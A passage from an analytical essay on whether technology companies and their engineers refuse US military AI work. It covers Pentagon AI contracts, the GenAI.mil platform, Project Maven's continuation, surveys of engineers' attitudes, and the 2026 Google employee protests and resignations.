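The public record of payments for this work remains poor. Poulson has since reported a separate OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command for $3.5 million, more than the Pentagon is publicly known to have committed under the $200 million agreement. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on classified systems: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the newer AI developer Reflection. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the department had released "virtually no details" of the terms. She was concerned that there was too little restraint on military AI, and neither side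 worried that the companies would refuse.

### GenAI.mil

The most widely used product of these relationships is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service for unclassified work. When it opened in December 2025, its first chatbot was Gemini, made by Google, the company whose withdrawal had started the argument.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, is open to about three million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) covers the six months to June and describes the 1.5 million as daily users. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the July total but does not call them daily users. Both totals more likely count everyone who has tried the service than everyone who opens it each day. OpenAI's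 ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Some of this use is compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. User counts also don't measure what the Pentagon pays, but they do show that three leading AI developers now supply AI for the department's everyday work as well as for a few special projects.

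### Companies that wanted defense work all along

People who think Silicon Valley has become willing to work with the military often point to Palantir and Anduril. Palantir's defense revenue grew by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, according to a Brennan Center analysis cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Pentagon has paid it at least $1.4 billion since 2008. By mid-2020 Anduril had a contract worth up to $250 million for surveillance towers, from the border agency rather than the military, and a DARPA contract worth up to $100 million for battle-management work. By May 2026 it was publicizing new missile contracts with the Pentagon.

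The growth of these two companies cannot show that anyone changed their mind, because neither ever refused to work with the military. Palantir, founded in 2003, took about $2 million early on from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund, and was working for national security agencies by 2008. In 2016 it sued the government to win an Army contract. Karp has always presented Palantir as an exception to the Valley's skepticism of government work.

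The objection is right. Palantir and Anduril show that the military can find engineers and investors in the technology industry who want its business, but only companies that built their business selling to consumers and offices can show whether the rest of the industry refused.

Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Oracle sold to the government throughout. Google changed its position, going from a pledge against weapons to a contract for "warfighting" prototypes in seven years. OpenAI went from a written ban on military use to placing engineers at military headquarters in about two years. Poulson found Facebook keeping its distance in 2020, but the company is now Meta, and one of its executives, Andrew Bosworth, has taken the oath as an officer in an Army unit that recruits technology executives. Twitter, renamed X, became part of xAI in March 2025, a few months before xAI won its own Pentagon agreement.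 There is no comparable evidence for Apple.

The gap that these companies closed also predated Maven, and much of it came from business concerns rather than moral objections. The consumer internet companies of the 1990s and 2000s mostly ignored the Pentagon because they could make more money elsewhere. Lauren Dailey, who bought technology for the Defense Innovation Unit in its early years, said that in Silicon Valley the Defense Department was "not even an important minority buyer". In September 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that the department's burdensome rules kept many businesses away. Distrust grew after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government had hacked technology companies to spy on citizens.

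In 2015 the Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit to sign contracts in months instead of years, and Dailey found a way to turn a successful prototype into a long-term purchase without a new competition. Some of the growth in sales since then is therefore due to the Pentagon becoming easier to sell to, which helps explain why sales could rise while employees were still protesting against them.

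### Maven after Google

Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and later Anthropic carried on the work of Project Maven after Google left, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The program began by picking out objects in drone footage and became the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for monitoring a battlefield and recognizing targets. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by March 2026 the system was in use across the department. It is now a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the budget.

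Maven lost some of the people best qualified to build it when Google left, and nobody can compare the system Palantir built with the one Google might have built. The work may have slowed for a while, as officials feared in 2018. But there is no public evidence that any military operation went without the software because Google had left, and the program grew far beyond the one Google's employees had objected to.

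Claude was already built into military systems by the time of the dispute with Anthropic. According to The Intercept, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude during the dispute in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's order to stop using it. Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

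The Pentagon has since given up newer versions of Claude under its own order. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon now wants several suppliers because "every month this industry changes".

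## Whether the engineers refuse

The third premise is that the people who build the technology will not do military work. An engineer who dislikes a military project may still do it, or may quietly move to another one. Some sign protest letters, and a few resign. The armed forces lose a supplier only if so many engineers leave that the work stops, or if managers give in to the protests, as Google's did in 2018. Signs of unhappiness among engineers are easy to find, but by themselves they are weak evidence of what the military can buy.

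### What engineers told the surveys

Between March and May 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked for AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) analyzes the 160 responses. Of the respondents, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project paid for by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral and under a quarter felt negative. West Coast respondents did not differ significantly from those on the East Coast, which counts against a claim about Silicon Valley in particular.

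The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about a Pentagon contract their employer might bid for and said how willing they would be to work on it. For a contract to predict extreme weather, 86 percent were willing if the work would help American disaster relief, and 81 percent if it would help global relief with allies. Only 42 percent were willing to work on augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Each group had between 19 and 27 people, and the 42 percent was eight people out of 19. Even if those 19 were a perfectly random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

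Engineers were also less willing to work on a third kind of contract, for the Pentagon's back-office operations, than on disaster relief. So fear of causing harm can't be the whole explanation, and some engineers may find military administration dull.

Respondents who read about a battlefield contract most often said they would avoid working on it. Across all the contracts, few said they would protest publicly or resign. The answers about avoidance are some of the better evidence for the premise, because counts of signatures and resignations miss engineers who quietly avoid a project. Some respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had already affected where they chose to work.

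The research organization RAND ran a larger survey from December 2020 to April 2021 and published it as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. Its 1,178 respondents were engineers at Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defense contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments, according to Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. RAND asked how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI, which is different from asking whether they would build them. Most were comfortable with many, such as managing supply lines or helping after natural disasters. About a third of the engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

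Seventy-one percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision, CSET reported in a later comparison of the two surveys. Anthropic refused to allow a similar use in 2026, so its position on that point was probably closer to ordinary engineering opinion than the Pentagon's was. Nearly 90 percent of RAND's respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. They also trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials, according to RAND's findings, reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. Engineers who object to a military contract may therefore be objecting partly to the executives who signed it.

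Both surveys had very low response rates. The later comparison gives a rate of 1.1 percent for RAND, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. For CSET's survey, it gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, while the original report gave 160 responses and 4 percent. The comparison does not explain the difference. The original figures are more credible. They are consistent, since 160 is 4 percent of 4,000, and a note explains that the rate falls to 3 percent if partly completed questionnaires are excluded. A rate of 1.4 percent would mean nearly 12,000 invitations, about three times as many as the original report describes.

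Whichever rate is right, more than 95 percent of the people invited did not answer, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Aiken and colleagues removed the references to defense and security from their invitation and saw no discernible change in the response, which suggests that the topic did not put people off. In RAND's invitation, James Ryseff told recipients that the Defense Department was paying for the study and would have access to the responses. That could have discouraged people who distrust the Pentagon, or attracted people who wanted it to hear their objections.

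The percentages therefore cannot be generalized to the whole industry. But even a modest number of willing engineers would disprove the claim that engineers as a body refuse, and both surveys found plenty. The gap between the figures for disaster relief and the battlefield is also more reliable than either figure alone, because it compares people who all chose to answer.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the "any lawful use" clause, and there seems to be no comparable survey of working engineers from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), a study of students looking for jobs. Of 90 computer science students who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 percent had no concern about military use of their labor, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. The students guessed that only 17 percent of their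 field would be concerned, so opposition may be more common than engineers assume.

The respondents' concern did not necessarily affect where they applied. Among the six job considerations the survey listed, pay came first and ethics last. One student wrote that a company's cloud services for the military "would not be sufficient to stop me from applying", though they would matter in deciding whether to accept a job. Abdalla and colleagues say their sample of 90 is too small to be representative. Two-thirds of the respondents were in Canada, where working for the American military raises different questions.

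### Google's staff in 2018 and in 2026

Google employees protested again in 2026, in smaller numbers and without success. Their first appeal supported a competitor, Anthropic. As its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, 691 Google employees and 96 OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*.

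On 27 April, when Google was close to its own agreement, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also argued that Google would be unable to see how the military used its models, because classified networks have no outside connection, and would have to rely on trust, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

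Google signed anyway. About a week after the letter, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had around a thousand signatures, roughly a fifth of the final count for the 2018 Maven letter, which had months to collect them. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. In 2018, managers also defended the Maven contract at first, but then gave way.

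At least three Google employees resigned publicly over its military work between the signing and the end of October, compared with about thirteen in the spring of 2018. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful". In July he published his account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He had lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, which he says was never evaluated. Turner's side had sympathizers near the top. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers had insisted that Google would not cave.

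Turner said he left because powerful people and institutions had broken their promises on AI ethics under pressure. He does not seem to have opposed all military work. In his framework, he assumed that Google would have government customers, and he argued that it could work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration.

*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable".

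Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. Her farewell letter urged colleagues to "stay human" and raised a broader objection, that she no longer believed Google's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Biddle contrasts her with other researchers who quit because they feared AI might someday turn against humanity. Counting everyone who left an AI company on principle would therefore exaggerate the opposition to military work.

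Liguori had begun her activism in August 2025, when she returned from maternity leave and started campaigning against Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon have had since 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Google conceded nothing on the contracts after Liguori spoke out, but Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that an executive told British staff the company would not enforce its lifetime ban on disparagement against former employees who criticize it.

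Much of the protest at other companies has also been about Israel. Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr in October 2024, the day after he organized a vigil on its campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. He had helped start No Azure for Apartheid, a group of employees who object to the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, which sides with the protesters, still describes them as a small fraction of the workforce. Some of them surely oppose American military contracts as well, but refusing to help the Israeli military in one war is weak evidence that engineers will not work for the American military.

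OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon led to dissent among its staff and at least one senior resignation. Altman later apologized and promised to renegotiate, so the staff protest may have had some effect. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, and OpenAI had good reason to listen to them because it sells subscriptions to the public.

### Why the protest failed in 2026

The most common explanation is that engineers have become easier to replace. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that companies hoped AI might take over some of their work. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed. Neither offers evidence that fear for their jobs kept Google's staff from signing. The student survey gives some indirect support, since many respondents said the poor job market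 had made them less choosy. The explanation fits an ordinary programmer better than a leading AI researcher, who can probably still find work elsewhere.

Laura Nolan also said that Google learned from Maven to control internal discussion, and that it had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. Consistent with this, Liguori told Breese that Google deleted links she had posted to news articles about Nimbus if they contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language. The DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter, and that many did not know about the deal because management never clearly announced it. These three accounts also come from participants, but they are specific and compatible. Secrecy alone cannot explain the difference, because Google kept Maven secret from most of its staff for months and the protest grew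 anyway.

Google's rivals accepted similar terms, which let managers argue that a refusal would achieve little. But managers could have made much the same argument in 2018, when Google left Maven even though its rivals wanted the work.

Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was a new penalty for refusing. Google faced nothing like it when it left Maven. The designation is well documented, and its timing makes it likely that it influenced Google's later decision. There is no public evidence of how much, since Google has not explained that decision in those terms.

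Google's own change of mind probably mattered at least as much. In 2018 the company could satisfy its critics by letting one small contract lapse. By 2026 its leaders wanted military business, and they had dropped the pledge against weapons a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.
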